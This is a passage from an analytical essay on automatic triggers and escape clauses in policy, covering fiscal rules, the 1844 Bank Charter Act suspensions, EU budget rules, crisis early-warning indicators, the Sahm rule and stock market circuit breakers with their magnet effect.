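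Some rules have no formal escape clause, but a government can break them and accept a penalty. Halac and Yared (2019), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, found that the best penalty is either zero or the largest available. Under certain conditions, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest penalty for any breach. If the available penalties are weak and extreme shocks are rare, the limit should be tight enough that governments break it in those shocks. A limit loose enough for governments to meet in every disaster would barely constrain them in ordinary years, so an occasional breach does not prove that a rule is badly designed.

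### Britain's Bank Charter Act

Britain's Bank Charter Act of 1844 set a strict rule with no escape clause. It let the Bank of England issue £14 million of banknotes backed by securities, but the Bank had to hold gold against every further note. People could exchange notes for gold on demand, and the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, wanted to make sure the Bank could always pay. Walter Bagehot wrote in *Lombard Street* (1873) that under the Act "the currency manages itself". He thought many people had rashly concluded that the Bank no longer had any public responsibility.

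The rule caused trouble in panics. *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, a post by Huang and Thomas on the Bank of England's staff blog, explains that frightened lenders wanted the Bank's notes because they were the safest asset. The Bank's reserve of notes could run out while it still had plenty of gold. As the reserve fell, people hurried to borrow what was left.

In October 1847, after London firms appealed for help, the prime minister and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the Bank allowing it to exceed the limit. The panic subsided almost at once, and the Bank never had to use the permission.

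The next crisis, in 1857, began with trouble in American trade. The Chancellor told Parliament (*HC Deb 04 December 1857 vol 148 cc145-226*) that the Bank had raised its interest rate from 6% to 10% in about a month, but its note reserve still fell from about £4.5 million on October 10 to £1.4 million on November 18. Ministers wrote another letter, and this time the Bank exceeded the limit, so the government had to ask Parliament for a law protecting the Bank from legal penalties. Ministers wrote a third letter in 1866, after the lender Overend, Gurney and Company collapsed, but the Bank again stayed within the limit.

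When it suspended the Act, the government told the Bank by letter to charge high interest on its emergency loans, at least 8% in 1847 and 10% in the later crises. In 1847 and 1857, ministers also summoned Parliament early to account for what they had done. During the 1857 debates, one member complained that Parliament was acting on "very slender evidence" (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 December 1857 vol 148 cc274-313*). The government had said that the Bank must not profit from the suspension, but Huang and Thomas found no evidence that the Bank ever handed over its extra earnings, and its dividends usually rose after a crisis.

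Peel defended the first suspension of his law. He said, in a passage the Chancellor quoted in 1857, that a panic "cannot be foreseen or provided against by law". He admitted that the Act had failed to prevent panics but thought it had secured the exchange of notes for gold. The suspensions did not obviously threaten that aim. In 1857, according to the Chancellor, gold had already stopped flowing abroad when ministers wrote their letter, and people at home wanted notes. Anson, Bholat and colleagues, in *The Bank of England as lender of last resort*, used the Bank's daily ledgers to study its lending in all three crises and found that it broadly followed Bagehot's advice to lend freely, at high interest and against good security.

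Critics thought the suspensions discredited the Act. *Bank Notes Part 9*, from an old banking manual, argues that something must be wrong with a law that everyone knows the government will suspend in the next panic. Huang and Thomas think this expectation helped. The note reserve came under little pressure in the crises of 1878 and 1890, probably because people assumed the government would suspend the Act if necessary.

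After 1847, few people could have believed that the limit would hold in a severe panic, but it still applied in ordinary years, and the Bank kept exchanging notes for gold. In that sense, the option to suspend the rule preserved it. It is harder to tell whether it also made lenders more careless. Two more panics followed within 20 years, but Britain had also had crises in 1825 and 1837, before the limit existed.

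### The European Union's budget rules

Members of the European Union have agreed to limit their budget deficits to 3% of national income and their public debt to 60%. In 2003, France and Germany were over the deficit limit, and the other governments suspended the disciplinary procedure.

The EU added a formal escape clause to its budget rules in 2011. In a severe downturn across the euro area or the whole EU, members may depart from the normal requirements if doing so does not endanger their finances in the medium term. They first used this general escape clause in March 2020, when the pandemic was closing businesses across Europe. Nearly every member went over the deficit limit that year. Without the clause, they would have had to cut spending in a collapsing economy or ignore the rules together.

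Ending the suspension was harder. In March 2021, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed to decide when to end it mainly by whether output had returned to its level at the end of 2019. Output reached that level in the second half of 2021. The Commission had planned to end the suspension after 2022 but extended it by a year, citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices. These were real problems, but Europe was no longer in the kind of downturn that justified the suspension. Finance ministers could have objected, but ending the suspension on schedule would have required them to tighten their own budgets sooner.

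The rules returned in revised form in 2024. That July, the EU opened disciplinary procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. In 2025, however, more than half of its members obtained national exemptions of up to four years so that they could spend more on defense.

The 2020 suspension probably protected the rules, because it gave governments a lawful way to do what they would have done anyway. The extra year and the defense exemptions weakened the rules by making it easier for governments to expect another exception. The rules are also weak because the EU has never fined a government for running an excessive deficit.

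Britain and the EU differed in who had to approve suspending the rules. British ministers had to justify themselves to Parliament, while EU governments voted on relief for their own budgets. In the United States, several authorities must agree before regulators can use the systemic risk exception for failing banks. AI companies, by contrast, often decide for themselves whether to use the escape clauses in their safety policies.

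### Automatic policy that legislators can change

In 2021, former Congressional Budget Office director Peter Orszag, former Treasury secretary Robert Rubin and economist Joseph Stiglitz proposed budget policies that would adjust automatically but that legislators could still correct. They argued that economic forecasts are too uncertain for Congress to settle on one long-term plan, according to The Fiscal Times' *Orszag, Rubin and Stiglitz Call for a New Fiscal Framework*.

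They wanted the government to rely more on automatic stabilizers such as unemployment insurance. A permanent infrastructure program would spend more during downturns or when expected returns were high. The government would tie Social Security, the public pension system, to life expectancy and borrow for longer periods so that a sudden rise in interest rates would do less damage to the budget. Legislators would then have fewer routine decisions and could concentrate on corrections. The three called their proposal "more a sketch than a full fiscal plan".

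An ordinary escape clause requires officials to act to suspend a rule. Under this proposal, help would arrive in a recession even if Congress were deadlocked, and legislators would have to pass a new law to stop it. That requirement is probably enough to protect extra spending in a recession, which few legislators would want to block, but it may not be enough to protect a pension formula that pays people less, or later, as they live longer. Congress limited its own future spending in 2011, then raised the limits in 2013, 2015 and 2018.

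## Choosing the indicator and the threshold

Lawmakers who want help to start without a new vote must choose a statistic and how bad it has to get before the help begins. A threshold that is easier to reach misses fewer crises but causes more false alarms, and the best balance depends partly on how rare crises are.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose crises strike in 4% of years, and an indicator gives a signal before 80% of them but also in 15% of calm years. In 1,000 yearly records from many countries, there would be 40 crises and 960 calm years. The indicator would catch 32 crises, miss 8 and raise 144 false alarms, so only 32 of its 176 signals, or about 18%, would be correct.

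Officials who act on every signal make 4.5 needless responses for each useful one. Acting on every signal is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of acting before a crisis is more than 4.5 times the harm from a needless response.

This calculation compares acting on the signal with never acting. Officials can also move the threshold, as in this invented extension of the example.

| Threshold | Crises caught (of 40) | False alarms | Share of signals that are right | Extra false alarms per extra crisis caught |
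|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 24 | 48 | 33% | 2 |
| Middle | 32 | 144 | 18% | 12 |
| Loose | 38 | 384 | 9% | 40 |

If the benefit is 8 times the cost, the middle threshold is better than doing nothing, but the strict one is better still. Moving from strict to middle catches 8 more crises but also adds 96 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if the benefit is more than 12 times the cost.

### Scoring an indicator

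Researchers often score an indicator with a weighted loss, such as

θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of calm years with a false alarm),

where θ is the weight, between 0 and 1, on missing a crisis. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *‘Real Time’ Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, used a loss function to rank indicators for 18 countries. With equal weights, the indicator in the example has a loss of 0.175. Never acting has a loss of 0.5, so the indicator looks very useful.

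Peter Sarlin proposed that the formula also account for how rare crises are. If each error counts in proportion to how often it happens, the indicator's loss with equal weights is 0.076, while never acting has a loss of only 0.02. The formulas give different results because "equal weights" means something different in each. A missed crisis counts as much as one false alarm in Sarlin's formula but as much as 24 in the simpler one, because there are 24 calm years for every crisis.

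Alessi and Detken (2014) replied in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems* that results from Sarlin's approach are too sensitive to small changes in the weight. For example, raising the weight on missed crises from 0.90 to 0.95 makes a missed crisis 19 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 9 times. Few committees could say which ratio they meant. The simpler formula still requires this judgment but makes it harder to see.

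Some models estimate the probability of a crisis directly. Officials can then act whenever the probability is above C/(B + C), where *B* is the benefit of acting before a crisis and *C* is the cost of a false alarm. If *B* is 9 times *C*, they should act when the probability is above 10%. *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* (Sarlin and von Schweinitz, 2017) found that thresholds set from preferences in this way were more stable and gave better predictions on new data than thresholds chosen for their performance on past data.

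Researchers can also compare indicators without choosing weights. They plot the share of crises caught against the share of calm years with a false alarm for every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A worthless indicator gives a straight diagonal line, because a threshold that catches, for example, 30% of crises also raises false alarms in 30% of calm years. The area under the curve is 50% for such an indicator and 100% for a perfect one.

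*Predictable Financial Crises* (2022) applied this method to 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. A country is in the business "red zone" when three-year growth in business debt, relative to national income, is in the top fifth of the sample and growth in share prices is in the top third. A crisis followed within three years in 45% of these cases, but the red zone preceded only 20 of the 50 crises. With thresholds loose enough to catch 80% of crises, only 21% of signals were followed by one. The area under the curve was about 74%.

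The study then examined when governments should act, assuming that a crisis costs one and a half years' output and that forceful early action reduces this damage by 30% but lowers output by 1% for two years if no crisis was coming. Under these assumptions, the best signal catches about 68% of crises, but only 31% of its alarms are correct. When presenting the findings, Greenwood (2024) argued that early action is justified unless missed crises cost implausibly little compared with false alarms.

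The weak point is the cost of a false alarm, for which the study had no rigorous estimate. It found that output grew at a fairly normal rate after false alarms. But these were credit booms that ended quietly, and their aftermath is little evidence of what governments would have lost by acting against them.

An indicator also has to signal at a useful time. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2013) includes timing and stability among its criteria for this reason. Banks need a long warning to build up capital, while a government that only wants to send people money can wait until a recession has begun.

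### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed a trigger for stimulus payments in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019). This trigger, the Sahm rule, signals a recession when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. Averaging over three months keeps a single unusual monthly figure from triggering the payments.

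The rule measures the change in unemployment because the rate in a healthy economy shifts over time. Sahm cites official estimates of this rate that range from 6.2% in 1978 to 4.6% in 2019. A trigger set at 6% unemployment could have fired in a healthy economy in 1978, but in 2008 it would not have fired until August. The Sahm rule fired in April 2008, when average unemployment was 5.0%.

A measure of change has the opposite weakness in a long slump. If unemployment rises from 4% to 9% and stays there, the 12-month low eventually becomes 9% too, and the indicator returns to zero. Sahm therefore used a different condition for ending the payments. After a severe recession, they would continue until unemployment was no more than 2 percentage points above its level when they began.

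The Sahm rule had an excellent record before 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) found that the rule had signaled all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month. The rule also gave signals in December 1959 and October 1969, a few months before recessions began, and a false signal in November 1976. Sahm counts only one false alarm in the postwar period, in 1959.

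Nine recessions are a small sample. A rule that caught only 72% of recessions would still have a 1-in-20 chance of catching nine in a row. Sahm also designed her rule knowing how unemployment had behaved in most of the nine. The Congressional Research Service notes that no theory explains why an increase of 0.5 percentage points should mean a recession.

### The signal of 2024

US unemployment was 4.0% in May 2024, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of about 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.6%, so the indicator reached 0.53 and triggered the rule.

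On the day of the signal, Sahm said, "I am not concerned that, at this moment, we are in a recession" (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). Household income and consumer spending were still growing, and 420,000 people had joined the labor force in July. But she thought the risk of a recession was rising and that the Federal Reserve should already have cut interest rates.

New workers can raise the unemployment rate even when nobody loses a job, because the rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the number who are either working or looking. If 96 people have jobs and 4 are looking, one immigrant who starts looking raises the rate from 4% to almost 5%. In the 2001 and 2008 recessions, the rate rose mostly because more people were unemployed, not because the labor force grew, according to Econbrowser (2024).

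New workers explained only part of the rise in unemployment in 2024. The Congressional Research Service found that people who had lost their jobs accounted for almost two thirds of the past year's increase. But layoffs were still low and total employment was growing, which is unusual in a recession.

No recession followed. GAO reports that the indicator stayed above the threshold in August and September and fell to 0.43 in October. If Sahm's payments had been law, the government would have sent out 0.7% of national income, or roughly $200 billion, when inflation was still a concern. But the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by half a percentage point that September, so nobody can be sure how the economy would have done without the cut.

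The indicator was at 0.35 in January 2026, when Sahm warned policymakers not to rely on it too heavily. In *I just don’t have a good feeling about this*, she told Pringle (2026) that employers were laying off few people but also hiring few. That was bad for people looking for work, even if it never became a recession. By mid-November, the indicator had fallen to 0.00, according to *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

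A shrinking labor force could now produce the opposite error. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Unemployment still fell, from 4.1% to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labor force. One economist called the report "awesomely strong", while others were alarmed. A loss of 6,000 jobs is tiny for the US economy, but if a recession began while people were leaving the labor force, the Sahm rule could signal it late or not at all.

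### Late, revised and local data

The unemployment rate is one of the better indicators for a trigger because the government publishes it within weeks. Figures for national output arrive later, and statisticians revise them often. Sahm estimates that officials would need at least two or three weak quarters of output to recognize a recession.

Even the unemployment rate changes a little after publication. Government statisticians revise recent figures each January, when they update their seasonal adjustments. Sahm found that her rule generally triggers a few months later with the figures available at the time than with fully revised ones. Testing a trigger only on revised data will therefore make it look faster than it would have been. Revisions are a bigger problem for the credit-to-GDP gap.

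Revisions can also create legal problems. If the first figure puts the indicator at 0.50 and a later one lowers it to 0.47, the government may already have sent the payments. Legislators can avoid disputes by specifying in the law that the first published figure counts. They should also specify what happens when there is no figure. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, a data series on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's website, has no value for October 2025, when a government shutdown prevented the monthly survey.

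Local figures can direct help to the places that need it, but they are less precise because they come from smaller samples. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a state with one hundredth of the national sample has about ten times the error. Using many triggers also makes a false alarm somewhere more likely. If each of 50 states has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 92%.

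One solution is to require many local signals at once. GAO has proposed a formula that would increase federal support for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, when the share of people with jobs falls in at least 26 states. The three-month average in each of these states would have to be below its level a year earlier, and this would have to happen two months in a row. Random errors in a few states could not trigger the increase, but a deep slump confined to 15 states could not trigger it either.

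### What happens when policy depends on the indicator

An indicator may work well for decades and then fail because governments start using it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. The usual example is Britain's money supply targets, since banks and borrowers could move their business into forms that the targeted measure did not cover.

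A year later, the American economist Robert Lucas argued more generally that a pattern found under one policy may disappear under another, because people base their behavior partly on the policy in force. In Kydland and Prescott's simulations, for instance, firms changed how they invested each time the government adjusted its tax credit.

The risk that a trigger will distort its own indicator depends on who can influence that indicator. A bank can delay recognizing losses to keep its capital ratio above a threshold. Traders who expect a halt can sell early, which pushes prices toward the level that triggers it. No single employer or household can noticeably change national unemployment, so people are unlikely to manipulate a trigger based on it, such as the Sahm rule, although firms might lay off workers more readily if they knew that payments would follow.

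A successful response can also make the indicator look less accurate. Suppose a trigger fires ten times, and nine recessions would follow if the government did nothing. If automatic payments prevent three of them, only six follow. An analyst who recommended a stricter threshold because of those results would weaken a useful program. Signals from financial markets already have a similar problem. Sahm notes that they give more false alarms than unemployment does, partly because the central bank responds to the same conditions.

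Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the Sahm rule a "statistical regularity" rather than an economic rule shortly before its 2024 signal. The rule failed that year because immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic had changed what a rise in unemployment meant. Goodhart's law does not explain the failure, because Congress has never tied payments to the rule.

### Adding indicators or human judgment

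A second indicator helps most when its errors have different causes from those of the first. *Predictable Financial Crises* compared its business red zone with a household red zone based on household debt and house prices.

| Condition for a signal | Share of crises caught | Share of signals followed by a crisis within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 40% | 45% |
| Household red zone | 48% | 37% |
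| Either one | 64% | 36% |
| Both at once | 16% | 79% |

Either condition alone is enough to trigger a mild response, but a drastic one calls for both. The 79% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 19 cases. With the best thresholds, using both kinds of data raised the area under the curve only modestly, to about 77%.

Similarly, the Sahm rule would not have fired in 2024 if it had also required a fall in total employment. But a condition that would have prevented the last mistake is easy to find. This one could delay help in the next recession if first estimates miss a fall in employment that appears only in later revisions.

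None of this restores discretion as long as the law specifies exactly how to combine the figures. If it only requires officials to "consider" six indicators, they can pick a convenient one, as they could with Plosser's interest rate formulas.

Human review can catch problems that a formula does not account for, such as a faulty survey. Sahm suggested one form of review, in which Congress would settle the size and design of the payments beforehand and the trigger would start a vote on whether to send them. This would save time, but reluctant legislators could still block or delay the payments.

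The earlier example shows how much the value of a review depends on the reviewers. Suppose each useful response brings a benefit of 10 and each false alarm costs 1. Without a review, the 32 useful responses bring 320 and the 144 false alarms cost 144, for a net gain of 176. If reviewers cancel two thirds of the false alarms and one tenth of the useful responses, the gain rises to 240. If they are reluctant to act and cancel half of the useful responses along with the same two thirds of the false alarms, the gain is only 112, which is worse than having no review.

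Reluctant reviewers are less able to block a response if it takes effect unless they stop it by a deadline, and if they may stop it only for a narrow reason, such as a data error. A reviewer who has to decide whether the economy is "really" in a recession, or whether an ambiguous test shows that an AI model is dangerous, still has most of the discretion that the trigger was supposed to remove.

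## Stock market circuit breakers and the traders who anticipate them

A computer system checks the S&P 500 against the US stock market's circuit breaker thresholds every second, so the circuit breakers need no reviewer. But traders know the thresholds, and if enough of them rush to sell before a halt, they may trigger it.

### The crash of 1987

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the futures regulator, later described the disorder. Price reports ran late on Monday. By midday on Tuesday, trading had stopped in many stocks because sellers far outnumbered buyers, and several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating. Traders heard rumors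 that clearinghouses, which guarantee payment between buyers and sellers, were in trouble. A rally on Tuesday afternoon averted wider financial problems.

Officials' discretion added to the uncertainty. Brady and Glauber, in *Circuit breakers are doing their job, but don’t close the markets*, recall that a reporter asked the SEC's chairman on Monday whether he had discussed closing the New York Stock Exchange with President Reagan. He said he had not, but that "anything is possible." Prices fell even faster over the next 45 minutes. They might have done so anyway, but anyone who thinks the authorities could close the market at any moment has a reason to sell immediately. In Hong Kong, the chairman of the exchange closed it without warning, and it took a week to reopen.

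Nicholas Brady led the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Reagan appointed to study the crash. The task force argued that overloaded systems and improvised halts had already acted as circuit breakers of a kind. It recommended planning halts in advance and coordinating them across stocks, options and futures, because traders who could not sell in one market would otherwise sell in another.

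The task force had seen how closely these markets were linked. Many large investors used portfolio insurance, which limited their losses by selling stock index futures as prices fell. The task force thought this had accelerated the crash, although Kodres notes in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that later studies questioned how much it mattered.

When the SEC approved the halts, it said they were not an attempt to stop markets from reaching new price levels. France, Switzerland and Israel had strict trading limits in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses, according to *Critical Market Crashes*.

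### From 250 points to 7%

The exchanges adopted their first market-wide halts in October 1988 and have changed them several times. The table leaves out some short-lived versions.

| In force from | Index | Thresholds | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (then 12% and 19%) | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points (4.5% and 7.1% by that October) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
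| 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | Up to 1 hour; up to 2 hours or the rest of the day; the rest of the day |
| 2013 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; the rest of the day |

The first thresholds were fixed numbers of points, so they tightened automatically as share prices rose. By July 1996, a 250-point fall was only 4.5% of the Dow. The exchanges raised the thresholds early in 1997, but by less than the SEC wanted.

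On October 27, 1997, the Dow reached the 350-point threshold at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for the first time. It resumed at 3:06, and within 24 minutes the Dow had fallen another 200 points and reached the second threshold. The second halt was supposed to last an hour, but only half an hour of the trading day remained, so the market closed early. The next day, the Dow rose 4.7%.

The President's Working Group considered the first halt a false alarm. The Dow had already fallen by 4.5% or more on 11 days since 1945. Securities firms had few problems carrying out orders, and most traders spent the halt waiting for it to end. In April 1998, the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%.

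The circuit breakers next erred by failing to halt trading during the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow was down more than 9% at one point and recovered much of the loss within minutes. A few shares traded for as little as one cent. The drop fell just short of the 10% threshold, but reaching it would not have triggered a halt, because the rule allowed none at that level after 2:30 p.m. and the plunge began at 2:32. The exchanges then lowered the thresholds and switched from the Dow to the S&P 500, which covers more companies.

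Under the current rules, the halts at 7% and 13% can begin only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. The 20% threshold applies until the close at 4:00. The 3:25 cutoff is a response to the market's early close in 1997. Many options and other contracts settle at closing prices, and the Working Group warned that an early close on a day when they expired could have caused severe losses.

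The flash crash also led to price bands for individual stocks. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes bands set 5% or 10% above and below a price based on the previous five minutes of trading. If the best available price reaches the edge of a band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

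Pauses in individual securities are far more common than market-wide halts. In March 2020, they affected over 28% of stocks on the two main US exchanges, compared with 1.4% that January (Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*). They can also go wrong in large numbers, as on one day in August 2015, when 327 exchange-traded funds had more than 1,000 halts between them (Bloomberg's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*). Even so, Brugler and Linton (2014) found in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* that suspending one stock might not improve trading in it but did help keep poor trading conditions from spreading to others in a falling market.

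### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker tripped four times in eight trading days as the pandemic spread. The times and prices below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and the securities industry's self-regulator prepared with advice from trading firms.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
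|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On March 16, trading stopped one second after the market opened, before most stocks in the index had held their opening auctions. Connault (2020), of the stock exchange IEX, explains that the March 9 halt came late because the S&P 500 uses a stock's previous closing price until the stock trades. Some stocks took minutes to open, so the index opened only 3.6% down, although a popular fund that tracks it had already fallen 7% about 20 minutes before the opening. If the index had used current prices for every stock, the halt would have begun at 9:30:01. As it was, anyone watching the fund had four minutes of trading to anticipate the halt.

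Futures caused another problem. Before three of the halts, S&P 500 futures had already fallen 5% overnight, the most their own rules allowed. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a paper by the trading firm Optiver, shows that total turnover fell while futures were at this limit and that much of the remaining trading moved to the fund, as one would expect from the Brady report. The futures exchange later widened its overnight limit to 7%.

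The United States does not appear to have had a market-wide halt since March 2020. In 2026, the market information site Octagon AI still listed that month's halts as the most recent. The exchanges continue to rehearse for halts, and NYSE (2026) told its members to prepare for an industry-wide test on April 11 of that year.

Halts have been more frequent abroad. South Korea's exchange stopped trading on August 5, 2024, and Indonesia's on April 8, 2025. South Korea had unusually many halts in 2026, mostly because investors repeatedly sold off chipmakers whose profits depended on AI spending. Its rule stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, has been down at least 8% for a minute, and again at 15%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day (Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026)).

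The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counted five trading halts by June 26. Others followed on July 7, 13, 28 and 29. The paper called the July 29 halt the eighth of the year, but the dates make it the ninth. On July 28, the index kept falling after the halt and closed down 10.84%, and the next day it fell another 8% and trading stopped again (Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026)). The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported another halt on November 6.

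### Why a pause might help

In a fast-falling market, a buyer does not know what price an order will get. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $95 and sees it trading at $90. By the time the order arrives, the price could be $97 after a rebound, or $80 because of bad news the investor has not heard. Many such buyers stay away, so the price falls further. Sifat and Mohamad trace this argument to the economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein.

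During a US halt, the exchanges keep accepting orders but do not carry them out. They publish how many more shares people want to sell than buy, then reopen each stock with an auction at a single price. An investor who thinks a share is worth $95 can place an order to buy it for $95 or less. If enough buyers do this, the price recovers.

Kodres points out that a trading halt also gives a futures clearinghouse time to demand money from traders and check whether its members can pay. Futures traders must cover their losses every day, and the clearinghouse can demand extra money sooner if prices move sharply. But an investor who needs to sell shares to meet such a demand cannot do so while trading is stopped.

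Investors can also run on the stock market as depositors run on a bank, selling because they expect others to sell. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, call the circuit breaker the standard regulatory tool against such runs. A trading halt is more credible than a deposit freeze because few people suffer much from waiting 15 minutes to sell shares, so officials have little reason to cut it short.

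### The magnet effect

The main argument against halts is the magnet effect, the tendency of prices to speed toward a halt threshold because traders rush to sell before it is reached. Suppose a fund has to sell $10 million of shares today to repay a loan. It would normally spread its sales over the afternoon to avoid pushing the price down. But if the index is already down 6.5%, the fund's manager may worry that a halt will keep the fund from selling until prices are lower, and sell everything at once. When many managers do this, their sales push the index's decline to the 7% threshold for a halt.

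Traders who are not in a hurry might instead hold back near the threshold because they will soon be able to trade in an orderly auction. Theory alone does not establish which response is stronger, but a longer halt should increase the urge to get out before it begins, because a closure until the next morning, for example, leaves investors exposed to a whole night of news.

The events of October 27, 1997, fit this pattern. The President's Working Group found no clear magnet effect before the first, 30-minute halt. Just before 2 p.m., the Dow came within seven points of the threshold and then recovered about 70 points. After trading resumed, traders knew that another 200-point drop would probably close the market for the day. Large stocks then fell by about 0.10% a minute, compared with 0.03% a minute before the first halt. The Working Group thought the second threshold had some magnet effect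 but said one afternoon could not prove it.

### How the model works

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) presents a model in which the magnet effect appears without panic. The model covers one trading day, during which news about a stock's value arrives continuously. The stock pays out that value at the end of the day, and optimists and pessimists disagree slightly about what it will be. In the main example, the optimists' beliefs are correct and they start with 90% of the wealth. They borrow money from the pessimists to buy extra shares, and the pessimists bet on a fall by selling shares they do not own.

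Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of what the two groups think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth. If the optimists value it at $100 and the pessimists at $98, the price *P* satisfies

1/P = 0.9/100 + 0.1/98,

which gives about $99.80.

Now suppose that the market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls 5%. An optimist who still owes money when it closes can't sell if more bad news arrives, and could lose everything. In the model, nobody will accept even a small chance of that, so the optimists have to sell shares to pay off their loans before the closure. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and they will put all their wealth into the stock only if they think the price is low enough. The price at closure is therefore $98, even though the pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth.

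The price falls from $99.80 to $98 in several steps. Optimists see the closure coming and begin selling before the price reaches the threshold, so each piece of bad news lowers the price more than it would otherwise. A quarter of the way through the day, the price can be up to 1.2% lower than it would be after the same news without a circuit breaker. Three quarters of the way through, the difference is at most 0.3%, because a closure would leave investors unable to trade for less time.

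The effect on volatility, the typical size of price movements, is larger. News alone would move the stock by about 3% a day. Without a circuit breaker, volatility never rises much above 3.2%. With one, it reaches 6% at the threshold early in the day and 4.5% late in the day. The circuit breaker therefore makes the index more likely to reach the threshold. Regulators who choose a threshold by counting how often prices fell that far in the past will underestimate how often it will halt trading, which is a case of the problem behind Goodhart's law.

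The circuit breaker also makes very large falls within a day less common, since trading stops. But in the 2017 model, a pause cannot improve the way the market works, because investors always know the current price and can trade at it until the closure. In the published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), a circuit breaker can raise or lower welfare. The result depends on whether people trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023).

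The model fits a closure for the rest of the day, such as the US halt at 20%, much better than a 15-minute pause. The published study also tested the model's predictions on S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a threshold, and that volatility rose faster the closer it came. The model predicts this, but a market that has fallen 6% in a day is usually in serious trouble, and its volatility would probably be high even without a threshold.

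### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 after a severe fall in share prices the previous year. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

On January 4, the first day of the new rule, the index reached both thresholds. Its loss grew from 5% to 7% within seven minutes of the end of the first halt. On January 7 it reached both again, and the whole trading session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator had kept the discretion to drop the rule, and it suspended the rule that day, the fourth trading day after it took effect.

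The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so when trading resumed after the first halt, investors knew that a small further fall would prevent them from selling until the next day. The table compares China's rule with others that have been triggered.

| Episode | First and second thresholds | Consequence of the second | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5% and 7.1% | Closed for the day | Reached the second in 24 minutes |
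| China, January 4, 2016 | 5% and 7% | Closed for the day | Reached the second in 7 minutes |
| US, March 2020 | 7% and 13% | 15-minute halt | Fell as much as 12.2% but never reached the second |
| South Korea, July 28, 2026 | 8% and 15% | 20-minute halt | Closed down 10.8% |

The pattern suggests a magnet effect, but an index is also more likely to reach a second threshold by chance when it is close to the first. If the second US threshold in March 2020 had been at 9%, the index would have reached it on three of the four days. The market would have closed early on March 18, when it actually recovered to finish 5.2% down.

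China's regulator had also set a tight first threshold for a volatile market. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that China should have had wider thresholds than the United States because its share prices normally move more. Individual Chinese stocks already had a daily limit of 10%, so the new rule added little protection against extreme falls.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts on the two days failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. But we cannot tell from two days in one bad week how far prices would have fallen without the rule. The two days are strong evidence against closing the market for the day after a fall only slightly larger than the one that triggers a short halt, and weaker evidence against short halts in general.

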